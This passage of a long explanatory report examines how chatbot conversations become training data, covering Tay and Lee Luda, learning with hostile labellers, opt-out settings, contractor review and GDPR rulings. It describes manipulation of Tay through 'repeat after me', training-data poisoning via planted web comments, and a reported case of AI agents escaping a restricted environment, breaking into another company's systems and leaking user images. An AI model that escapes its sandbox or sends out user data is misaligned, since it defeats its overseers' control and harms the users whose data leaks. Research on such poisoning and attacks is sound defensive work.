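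Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits the Facebook investigation with leading to a lawsuit against the company in Kenya and a successful vote to unionize. Language models now do much of the labelling that people once did, as GPT-4o did for Mendu and colleagues. This reduces how much abuse people have to read, but those who still read it may not have better pay or support.

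Working conditions also vary widely between projects. A senior researcher closely supervised the two students in the June 2026 audit, who read 500 sentences in total. The Kenyan workers said Sama expected each labeller to label 500 passages, most of them far longer than those sentences, in two to four shifts.

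## What happened when chatbots learned from their users

Two early chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and South Korea's Lee Luda, are weaker evidence that hostile users can teach a chatbot to hate than people often claim. Tay's users got it to post abuse, but it is unclear how much of that abuse it had learned from them. Luda's hateful replies came from private messages that people had sent one another on a different service.

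### Tay

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and took it offline about 16 hours later. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. The company said it had filtered and stress-tested Tay but had overlooked this attack.

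Hostile users could have gotten the bot to post an offensive tweet in several ways, but only one involves learning in the sense that matters for training data. In that case, the bot would have stored their tweets or adjusted itself to them, then used what it had learned with other people. Users could also have told the bot to repeat a sentence, which might not have changed the bot at all, or steered a single conversation so that it picked up their tone and lost it when the conversation ended.

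Many of the worst tweets were repetition, because Tay would comply when a user wrote "repeat after me". It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in that ability or the bot picked it up. Tay also posted offensive claims that it had not been told to repeat. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that it was made up. That answer could have come from other users' tweets, from earlier in the conversation, or from the text Microsoft used to build the bot. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know how Tay answered the same question from a new user before and after the attack.

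Microsoft intended Tay to learn from conversation. It wrote that it expected the bot to improve through more interaction, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. But a company spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition at least as well as learning. There is good evidence that users attacked Tay and that it posted abuse, but much less that the attack changed the model. If the main weakness was the repeat function, cleaner training data would not have helped, but a filter on what Tay posted might have.

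### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda (also written "Iruda") on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and more than 750,000 people used it within a month.

Luda's language came from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. Scatter Lab collected people's KakaoTalk conversations through two other apps it ran, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love analysed them to estimate how much affection two people felt for each other. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of these apps to train Luda's model. It also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. When somebody wrote to Luda, the program replied with one of those messages.

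Luda's replies were therefore messages that real women had typed, presumably to partners and friends. Because a conversation has at least two sides, the collection probably included messages from many people who had never used either app. They were in the same position as the warehouse manager whose employee describes him to a chatbot.

Users soon posted hateful replies from the chatbot Luda. Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korean chatbot taken down because it ‘despised’ gays* (2021), a news agency story, reports that Luda said it "despised" gay men and lesbians, called people behind the #MeToo movement ignorant, and said it would "rather die" than live with a disability. The story traces these remarks to the message database.

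Some of the original messages may have been hateful, while others may have become hateful only when the program used them to answer a different question. "I said I don't like them" is harmless in a conversation about olives but hateful as a reply to a question about transgender people. Scatter Lab's chief executive similarly told Kim and Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that a sentence like "I don't like that person" becomes discriminatory only in some contexts. No filter that looked at each message alone could have caught replies of this kind, and nobody can tell how many of Luda's replies they made up without the original conversations.

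Scatter Lab's main filter for its chatbot Luda came from a six-month trial with about 2,000 people, in which the company looked for biased and violent words in the conversations and stopped Luda from using them. The chief executive called this insufficient, because 820,000 people eventually talked to the bot and found many more ways to provoke it.

Many users tried to provoke Luda or harass it sexually, but the public findings contain no evidence that their messages changed the database or the model. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* therefore puts too much of the blame on users when it describes Luda as "effectively hijacked by users". In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) later turned 609 conversations that users had posted on a forum into a test for language models. Of these, 300 were casual chat with no attempt to test Luda.

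### Leaked details and the penalty

Users also accused Luda of revealing names and addresses from private chats, as The Asia Business Daily's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* reports. Scatter Lab denied that anyone could be identified. The company said in a statement that it had removed names, email addresses, all numbers and any text in English letters, according to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Its chief executive later dismissed 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots as "either manipulated or mosaics".

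South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated for about 100 days and found instead that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also found that the company had published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 first names and 34 places, and showed people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The screenshots remain disputed, but the commission's finding about the GitHub leak does not depend on them.

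The commission's central finding was that Scatter Lab had used people's messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. By logging in to the two apps, users had accepted terms that mentioned "new service development". Scatter Lab argued that this covered Luda, though it regretted not having explained it more clearly. The commission held that nobody could have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would learn from their private messages and send some of them to strangers. Jo lists further violations in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*: the company had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

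In April 2021 the commission found eight violations and imposed penalties of 55.5 million and 47.8 million won, a total of 103.3 million won (about $92,900). This was its first such sanction against an AI company. The total comes to about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users.

A Seoul court ruled against Scatter Lab in June 2025, rejecting its arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won a person, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, so even the smallest award was more than 500 times the regulator's penalty per user. Scatter Lab appealed in July 2025.

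Luda's offensive replies and the lack of user consent both arose from the public reuse of intimate conversations. People write things to a partner that they would never say to a stranger, including cruel remarks and remarks that only make sense between the two of them. Scatter Lab would still have needed permission to use the remaining messages after removing every hateful one, and Luda could still have told people that it despised them even if every user had agreed.

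### Luda's return

Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that three days after suspending Luda, Scatter Lab decided to discard both the reply database and the trained model. The company maintained that the model posed no privacy risk because it stored only patterns, as numbers. That assumption is unsafe because even small language models leaked names and addresses in the tagging experiments.

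The company then updated its terms and asked users of Science of Love for consent again. In October 2022 it launched Luda 2.0, which generated new sentences instead of retrieving old ones. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that Scatter Lab had also replaced personal details in the training data and added a detector for abusive users and penalties for them. Generating sentences makes it much less likely that a stranger will receive someone's private message word for word, but doesn't rule this out.

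In a random sample taken before the relaunch, 99.56% of Luda's replies were safe, above the target of 99%. At that rate, someone who received 300 replies in a day would see one or two unsafe ones on average, and someone trying to provoke the bot would probably see more. Scatter Lab now reports about 2 million users.

### How conversations enter training now

Most developers now collect conversations first and train on them later, and they use them in several ways. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a racist joke, then click the thumbs-down button and reply with an insult when it declines. The effect of the racist request depends on how the developer uses the conversation.

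| Use | What the racist request does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An example to imitate | It is the situation in which the model learns to give the recorded reply | The recorded reply told the joke, or the developer also trained the model to write users' messages |
| A rating | It is the situation to which the thumbs-down applies | The model learns that refusing was a mistake |
| A follow-up message used as feedback | The same, with the insult as a sign that the reply failed | The model learns to placate abusive users |
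| A test | Developers put it to each new version of the model | The new version handles this wording but not others |
| Training for a classifier | It is a labelled example of abuse | Someone labelled it wrongly, or it is unlike what most users write |

A filter that deletes every offensive prompt would remove some risk from the first three uses and most of the value from the last two. Even for imitation, it would delete useful examples, such as a request for a racist joke followed by a good refusal, or the warehouse worker's question about a slur followed by helpful advice. In imitation data, a developer most needs to check the reply. With ratings, a thumbs-down can do harm even when the prompt and the reply are both fine.

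Recent research has focused on feedback, because users give it without being asked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) divides conversations into sets of three: the conversation so far, the model's reply, and the user's next message. If a user asks for a recipe and then writes "I'm vegetarian", the second message indicates what was wrong with the reply, though nobody rated it. The paper examines whether a model can learn from such messages alone to behave better in general and to adapt to each person.

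*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that uses people's written feedback and their long-term conversation history. It reports clear improvements over strong baselines when measured for individual users. The experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but the paper predicts much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its users after release. Its list of future work includes safer ways of scoring replies and personalisation that preserves privacy.

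Adapting a chatbot to one user carries different risks from using that user's feedback to train it for everyone. A user who keeps demanding racist jokes gives clear and consistent feedback. If the model adapts only to that user, the damage mostly stays in that user's conversations, although the company may still not want its product to write such jokes. If the same feedback is used to train the model for everyone, a few persistent users could affect people who never asked for such jokes.

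### Learning when some users are hostile

The most direct study of this problem, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It trained small classifiers to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users. Some users, the "helpers", labelled messages correctly, while others, the "trolls", gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each classifier learned from only 200 messages, about ten per user, to make the task hard.

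When all the users were helpers, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half were trolls, it rose to 31%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Removing all the incorrect labels and no others lowered it to 8%, but this requires already knowing which labels are incorrect.

The researchers then tried to find the trolls automatically. They split the messages into groups, trained a model on all but one group, and compared its predictions for the remaining group with the users' labels. They could delete each message whose label disagreed with the prediction, delete everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both.

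| What the filter removed | Error rate with half trolls | Error rate with helpers only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 4% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 5% |
| Everything from suspicious users | 23% | 6% |
| Both | 12% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues found that removing suspicious users was less effective than removing suspicious messages, and that combining the two produced the large gain. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that judging users works better than judging messages because trolls tend to be repeat offenders.

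The combined filter raised the error rate from 21% with no filter to 28% against what the paper calls "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all as safe. This may be the most realistic case, because nobody labels messages in an ordinary conversation, and a developer who trains on all of them is in effect treating every message as acceptable.

Ju and colleagues also examined conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the American public. Paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. Bad messages were again easier to find when the methods used each user's other messages. But this test covered only 527 messages, and it measured how well the methods found trolls, not how a chatbot performed after training on the remaining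 messages. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) mentions a plan to filter by user before any continual learning.

Another defence is to have several people judge each message. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) found that this can recover accurate labels even when most of the judges are trolls, provided the trolls are consistent with one another. It worked less well when the trolls answered at random, presumably because a program can correct for consistently wrong answers but not for random ones. Using this defence on private conversations would mean showing one user's messages to others.

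Filtering by user also reduces privacy. The developer has to know which messages came from the same person, whereas OpenAI says it separates conversations from accounts before training on them. A code that links a user's messages without naming them would be a reasonable compromise. But a long enough series of messages can identify someone by itself, as it would if the warehouse worker went on to mention a town, an employer and a shift.

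### Public comments as a way in

People can also try to influence a model without talking to it, by posting text where web crawlers will find it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in the comments under web pages would end up in a training corpus. They worked on saved copies of pages to avoid posting anything on real sites.

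The researchers estimate a 0.13% chance that a random page from a recent Common Crawl archive has a comment section, that a crawler's software would extract a comment planted there, and that the page would then pass filters like those used for Olmo 3. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, which is 0.067%. The estimate may be somewhat high, because some comment sections restrict who can post. Pages with planted comments passed the filters nearly as often as pages with ordinary ones, so the filters offered little protection against planted comments specifically.

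Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora containing small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival. The base models also favoured that company. Post-training weakened the effect, especially in the larger models, which is mildly reassuring about the far larger models that people use. The planted text was one-sided rather than abusive, so a toxicity filter would not be expected to remove it. Rewriting the corpus with a language model gave only partial protection, since about two thirds of the planted claims survived.

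### Whether waiting before training prevents a repeat

Collecting conversations first and training on them later protects against a sudden attack. If Tay's users really did change the bot within hours, a delay would have given Microsoft time to notice and discard their tweets. A delay doesn't prevent a bot from repeating what it is told, because that requires no training. It also doesn't stop attackers who are willing to wait, because they can leave comments on a web page until a crawler collects them.

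The protection also depends on how the developer uses the time. Scatter Lab started using the KakaoTalk messages in February 2020, ten months before Luda's launch, and spent six of those months testing the bot. It still released a system that could send a stranger's private words to anyone, and it relied mainly on a word list to guard against hate speech. Current developers have better classifiers, and their chatbots generate their own replies, so a failure exactly like Luda's is unlikely at a large company. A gradual shift towards pleasing abusive users would be harder to notice.

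The delay may also shrink if models learn continually from their users, which would give developers less time to inspect each batch of conversations. The model's own replies would also influence what people say to it next. Ju and colleagues left open whether mistakes would build up over repeated rounds of learning or correct themselves. A developer could find out fairly safely, before letting a model learn from the public, by running several rounds with a known share of simulated trolls and testing the model after each.

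This affects consent only in that a delay leaves time to ask for it. Scatter Lab had at least ten months to tell Science of Love users about its plans for their messages, but it didn't properly ask for their consent until after Luda was shut down.

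## What users agree to when their conversations are used for training

Unlike Scatter Lab, large chatbot companies generally mention training in their terms. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. A typical user has therefore "agreed" by accepting terms that few people read and leaving the training setting on.

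### Six companies' terms

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They read 28 documents from six American companies that, by some estimates, hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They did not cover xAI, the maker of Grok. The table gives their findings as of May 2025, updated for a change Anthropic made that September.

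| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed from 13; policy silent on training |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No: five years, or 30 days after opting out | Not allowed, though nobody checks ages |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | No: 18 months, unless the user changes it | Trains on those aged 13–18 only if they opt in |
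| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Allowed from 13; policy silent on training |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed, but excluded from training if signed in |
| Amazon | Apparently | Not specified | Yes | Unclear |

Amazon's entry in the first column comes from a notice in its chat window, because its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training. The two "unclear" entries mark where the study's table and text disagree. All six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

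King and colleagues conclude that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but one of the four, Google, asks teenagers to opt in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers only inferred it from policies that allow teenage users and don't mention any special treatment of their data.

The biggest shift in the period came in August 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would train on users' conversations unless they opted out. Previously, it had trained on them only if users opted in. The new rule took effect in September. Leaving the training setting on also lets Anthropic keep a user's conversations about 60 times as long as it could with the setting off.

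The companies also differ in what they use besides conversations. In 2025 Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files and said it tried to blur faces in images, while Google, Amazon and OpenAI said they might train on files. Meta's terms covered posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages.

Organisations, unlike individuals, are opted out of training by default. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on conversations from business, education or healthcare workspaces unless the organisation chooses to share them. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy automatically, but individuals who pay OpenAI don't. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the training setting is on by default for Plus and Pro subscribers as well as free users.

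### What OpenAI's switch controls

ChatGPT's main setting for training on user data is called "Improve the model for everyone". As of November 2026, turning it off did not stop all training on a user's data. Voice conversations have a separate control, and so does material from the user's programming environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to change the setting in each browser.

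There are also two exceptions for people who have opted out. OpenAI may train on sessions under programs such as Daybreak Blue, which give approved users access for more sensitive work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. It may also train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, even when the click is a complaint about a reply.

Temporary chats are the simplest way to keep one conversation out of OpenAI's training data. OpenAI doesn't train on them unless the user saves them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that parents can now manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account. King and colleagues found no such explanation in 2025.

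### One conversation, from typing to training

Suppose a warehouse worker asks ChatGPT, from a free account, about a slur their manager used, and has never opened the settings menu. The training setting is on by default, so OpenAI may train its models on the worker's message, the chatbot's reply and any files or images the worker added.

Before training, OpenAI separates the conversation from the account and masks personal details with a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that labels each token and masks those in eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The filter should replace the manager's name with a placeholder if the worker included it. But the original message names nobody, and no category covers a job, an employer or an incident at work, so the message would probably pass through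 unchanged.

OpenAI reports that, on a standard test, the public version of the filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was masked correctly. If each detail independently had a 2% chance of being missed, a conversation with 20 of them would have about a one-in-three chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

The filter can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. On one specialised test, its combined score for catching personal details and avoiding false alarms rose from 54% to 96% after a little further training. OpenAI uses a further-trained version, so its results may be better than the public model's. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool", that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and that its accuracy may vary between languages.

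A contractor may then read the worker's conversation and rate the reply. OpenAI's help pages don't explain how the company chooses conversations for review or training, so the worker can't find out whether this one was chosen.

If the worker learns about the setting a month later and turns it off, OpenAI promises only that it won't use new conversations for training. The worker can also delete the old conversation, and OpenAI will remove it from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the conversation and separated it from the account. That step hides the worker's identity, but it also means the worker can no longer have the conversation removed.

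Opting out does not change a model that has already learned from the conversation, though users can ask to have verifiable personal data removed from a model's outputs, as OpenAI explained in its 2025 overview.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to make public that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Among other things, the contractors were teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

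Reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the chatbot's "memories" of the user above the prompt, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. Together, such details can identify someone, which partly defeats the purpose of removing the username.

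OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, also asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI answered only after publication, pointing to a help page.

OpenAI's page on consumer data, as of 2 December 2026, discloses that authorised staff and outside service providers may read content to improve the models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI also asks users there not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. King and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's documents already discussed human review in 2025. But hardly anyone would come across these disclosures. Asked whether users know, one person who works with the prompts told Cox, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" was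 analysing their conversations.

Other companies use reviewers too. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review, and Constantin reports that this applies to users who "switch the setting on". That wording suggests that users must opt in, but King and colleagues report that the setting is on by default. Contractors working on Meta's chatbot told Business Insider in 2025 that they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

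Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI doesn't deny that contractors read chats, so much of the dispute will probably be about whether its help pages and settings gave users enough warning.

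Human review has an advantage over the automatic filters because a person can see that the warehouse worker is asking for help. Without reviewers, the company might learn less from such conversations or learn the wrong lesson. That is a good reason to ask users for permission to show their chats to a reviewer, but it doesn't mean they have given it.

### The leaked images

Less than two weeks after the Project Lily report, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents had sent data from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's training data, according to *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026).

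OpenAI found the leak during a review that began in July, after its agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. It said the images had leaked before it introduced the safeguards that followed that incident. The links were not publicly listed, and hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time OpenAI announced the leak.

It is hard to judge how serious the leak was. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them. Posting the 53 images would be a serious breach if they were photographs of medical letters, but an embarrassment if they were generated cartoons.

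*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it couldn't link the images back to accounts. This protects users from anyone who obtains the training data and tries to trace an image to an account, but it presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling the affected users what happened. Removing the account name does little for someone whose face is in the picture. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still contain personal details.

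The leak shows that agreeing to let a model learn from a file also means letting the company store a copy, which its staff, contractors and software may be able to access. A user who considered only whether a future model might repeat their words would have overlooked most of the risks.

### Whether leaving a setting on counts as consent

In news reports about the leaked images, Constantin wrote that they came from accounts that "let OpenAI train on their data", while Mills wrote that the same users had not opted out. Only Constantin's description treats leaving the setting on as permission.

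Leaving a setting on is reasonable evidence of agreement if people know what it permits and can easily change it. Changing ChatGPT's main setting takes only a few clicks once someone knows where it is, but learning what it permits is harder. King and colleagues needed at least six OpenAI documents to work out how the company used chats, and important facts often appeared only in secondary policies or help pages. They found that companies usually email customers about big changes to the main privacy policy but not about changes to other policies.

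They also criticise the wording of OpenAI's setting. In 2025, its description said that sharing content makes ChatGPT "better for you and everyone who uses it", which they regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. Whether or not OpenAI intended that, the description gave a benefit and no risks. It mentioned training but not that a person might see the conversation.

No chatbot company appears to have published the share of its users who opt out. King and colleagues rely on general research into defaults, which finds that most people don't change them, especially when they can't see a setting's effects. That probably holds for chatbots too, but the research doesn't show whether 2% or 30% of users opt out, or how many of the rest made a deliberate choice.

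There is a little evidence about what users expect. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts. Yet nearly half said they had discussed health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. People also tell their doctors things they consider highly sensitive, so this may not be the stark disconnect between concern and behaviour that the researchers describe. The survey shows that the default training setting covers material many users regard as more private than their email, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand the setting.

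Anthropic could provide much better evidence, because it has used both opt-in and opt-out. It should know what share of users opted in before September 2025 and what share left the setting on afterwards. If the figures were 10% and 80%, and the users were otherwise similar, the default would have determined the outcome for about 70% of them. If the two figures were close together, defenders of opt-out could fairly say that most users had never minded. Some of the difference might come from new wording or a more prominent notice, but even a rough comparison would add to what outsiders know.

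A company could also take a random sample of users who had left the setting on, ask whether they knew about it, explain that contractors may read their chats, and offer them the choice again. If few then switched it off, the default would look much more like consent.

### People who appear in other people's conversations

Even if the worker had knowingly agreed to everything, the manager wouldn't have. People ask chatbots about their partners, children, patients and colleagues, and they often paste in what those people wrote. In 2025 a researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had set to share publicly and Google had indexed. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, they included confidential contracts, alleged non-disclosure agreements and users' attempts to understand their relationships. The users had chosen to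 share these conversations, even if many misunderstood who would see them, but the other parties to the contracts and relationships had made no such choice.

OpenAI's example for Privacy Filter shows how masking can protect such people. In a made-up email, Maya Chen follows up with a colleague called Jordan about a product launch. The filter masks both names, Maya's contact details, the launch date and a project file number. If Jordan pasted that email into ChatGPT, Maya would be fairly well protected. But she might still object to her message being in a training corpus, and a competitor could learn a lot from the remaining text. Masking would work less well for an account of someone's affair or illness, because people who know them could recognise the story without any names.

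An opt-in default would reduce the amount of material about third parties, but they would still have no say in its use. A company could also mask more of this material, or leave out the conversations most likely to concern other people. Microsoft's exclusion of uploaded files in 2025 would have kept out many contracts and medical letters, but not text that users pasted into the chat.

### Asking for volunteers

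WildChat required users to opt in explicitly to sharing their conversations in exchange for free access. This is much better evidence of consent than a default setting left unchanged, because sharing was the purpose of the site and users didn't have to find a menu to learn about it. The volunteers also accepted more exposure than ordinary training involves, since anyone can download the public version of the dataset.

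The agreement wasn't entirely free of pressure, because people who couldn't afford a subscription elsewhere had more reason to accept it.

The drawback of relying on volunteers is that they can come mostly from one group, as in WildChat, where they were mainly people in IT. The warehouse worker, who has a job to lose, might never volunteer. A model trained mostly on volunteers' conversations might get better at debugging code but learn little about advising people who have been abused at work.

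These problems come partly from WildChat being a research site that few people outside technology would have heard of. A company that asked all its existing users to volunteer their conversations would reach a far more varied group. It could also count each volunteer equally, or give more weight to kinds of conversation that volunteers rarely share. Opt-out data is also biased, because it leaves out most business customers and the people who care enough about privacy to change the setting. That bias is probably smaller, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

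### What real conversations are worth

OpenAI says that training on real conversations makes its models more accurate and better at solving users' specific problems, and improves their general capabilities and safety. Microsoft similarly argues in its 2025 policy that varied conversations help its models serve different languages and regions. Both claims are plausible. For example, Project Lily included work on flattery, and a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear may show up most clearly with people who really want to hear it.

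Neither company quantifies the benefit. Some evidence suggests that training on users' conversations isn't essential for a good chatbot. Before September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the conversations of users who had opted in, and it was already a leading developer. King and colleagues point out that Apple doesn't train its AI systems on user data. Conversations may still be valuable, because Anthropic might have done even better with more of them, and it evidently thought the extra data worth a change that was bound to annoy some customers.

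A company could measure the benefit by post-training three copies of the same base model. It would train the first on all the conversations that the default makes available, the second on only those from people who had explicitly agreed, and the third on a random sample of the first set, equal in size to the second. Comparing the first and third would show how much the extra conversations help, and comparing the second and third would show how much is lost because volunteers differ from other users. The tests would need to include sensitive requests like the warehouse worker's, where a shortage of volunteers is likely to matter most.

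## What data protection law says about training on personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. A company needs a legal ground to use this information, and the realistic grounds for training a model are consent and legitimate interest. Consent requires a clear act of agreement, so a user who simply leaves a default setting on has not consented. In Europe, companies that train on user data by default therefore have to rely on legitimate interest.

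### A health question in the training data

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot whether she can drink alcohol while taking epilepsy medication, and the company keeps the conversation for training. To rely on legitimate interest, the company has to meet three conditions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, restates them in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

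1. **The company needs a legitimate interest.** Wanting a better chatbot will usually do. According to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, the board's Opinion 28/2024 uses an assistant that talks to users as one of its examples.
2. **It has to need the data.** The company would have to explain why invented questions, volunteers' questions or a version without personal details wouldn't work as well. For volunteers' questions, the three-model comparison proposed in the previous section would help to settle this.
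3. **The woman's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's.** The Opinion tells regulators to consider what people can reasonably expect, and whether the data was already public. Hers wasn't. In the company's favour, it might have removed her name and given her an easy way to object.

Even if the company meets all three, the GDPR forbids it to use health data unless a specific exception applies, because health is one of the "special categories" of data that the law protects more strictly. For a private health question, the obvious exception is explicit consent. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that the board left special categories out of the Opinion, so it doesn't settle how these rules work for AI.

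Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest AI companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026), it warned companies not to train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. It also disclosed that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. The companies have promised not to. The commission considers such training unlawful, partly because the people those users correspond with probably don't know an agent is reading their messages.

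The warehouse manager from earlier sections is in much the same position. However, the statement is mainly about agents connected to other services, and the worker typed the message directly into a chatbot. The commission also reminds people to use companies' opt-outs, so it probably doesn't think all opt-out training is illegal.

The company could avoid most of these difficulties by making the woman's question truly anonymous, since the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. That might be possible for one sentence about alcohol and a common drug, but each added detail about her life would make it harder.

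Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models* reports that the European Data Protection Board considers a finished model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their data by querying it. Under that test, Scatter Lab's argument that its model held only patterns stored as numbers would not be enough by itself to show that the model was anonymous.

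If a company trains a model unlawfully but the model passes the anonymity test, the earlier violation shouldn't affect whether using the model is lawful, as long as that use involves no personal data. Regulators could still fine the company for the training. They can also order it to erase the data it used unlawfully, though that wouldn't affect an anonymous model.

### The German ruling on Meta

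Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts led to both the Opinion and the best-known European court ruling on AI training. Meta announced the plan in June 2024, then postponed it after the Irish regulator and others objected. The regulator asked the EDPB for its view. After the EDPB adopted the Opinion in December, Meta added a right to object and measures to remove identifying details to the plan, and set a new start date of 27 May 2025.

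The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW filed an urgent application with the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training a model on its users' posts. According to the judgment, which the association has published, it argued that Meta hadn't shown the training to be necessary, that the safeguards would achieve little in practice, and that the plan broke the ban on using special categories of data. Meta replied that no less intrusive option would work as well, and that it needed the posts to teach the model about regional customs.

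The court rejected the application on 23 May 2025 and accepted legitimate interest as the legal ground. It also dismissed a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from their services. The court held that putting partly de-identified fragments from Facebook and Instagram into one training set was not "combining" in the legal sense, because Meta was not linking one person's data across the two. It acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree.

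The decision is a weaker precedent than a full ruling would be, because the court made only the summary review that urgent cases allow. The judgment is final, as Loschelder (2025) notes, but only for the urgent application. The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the decision convincing.

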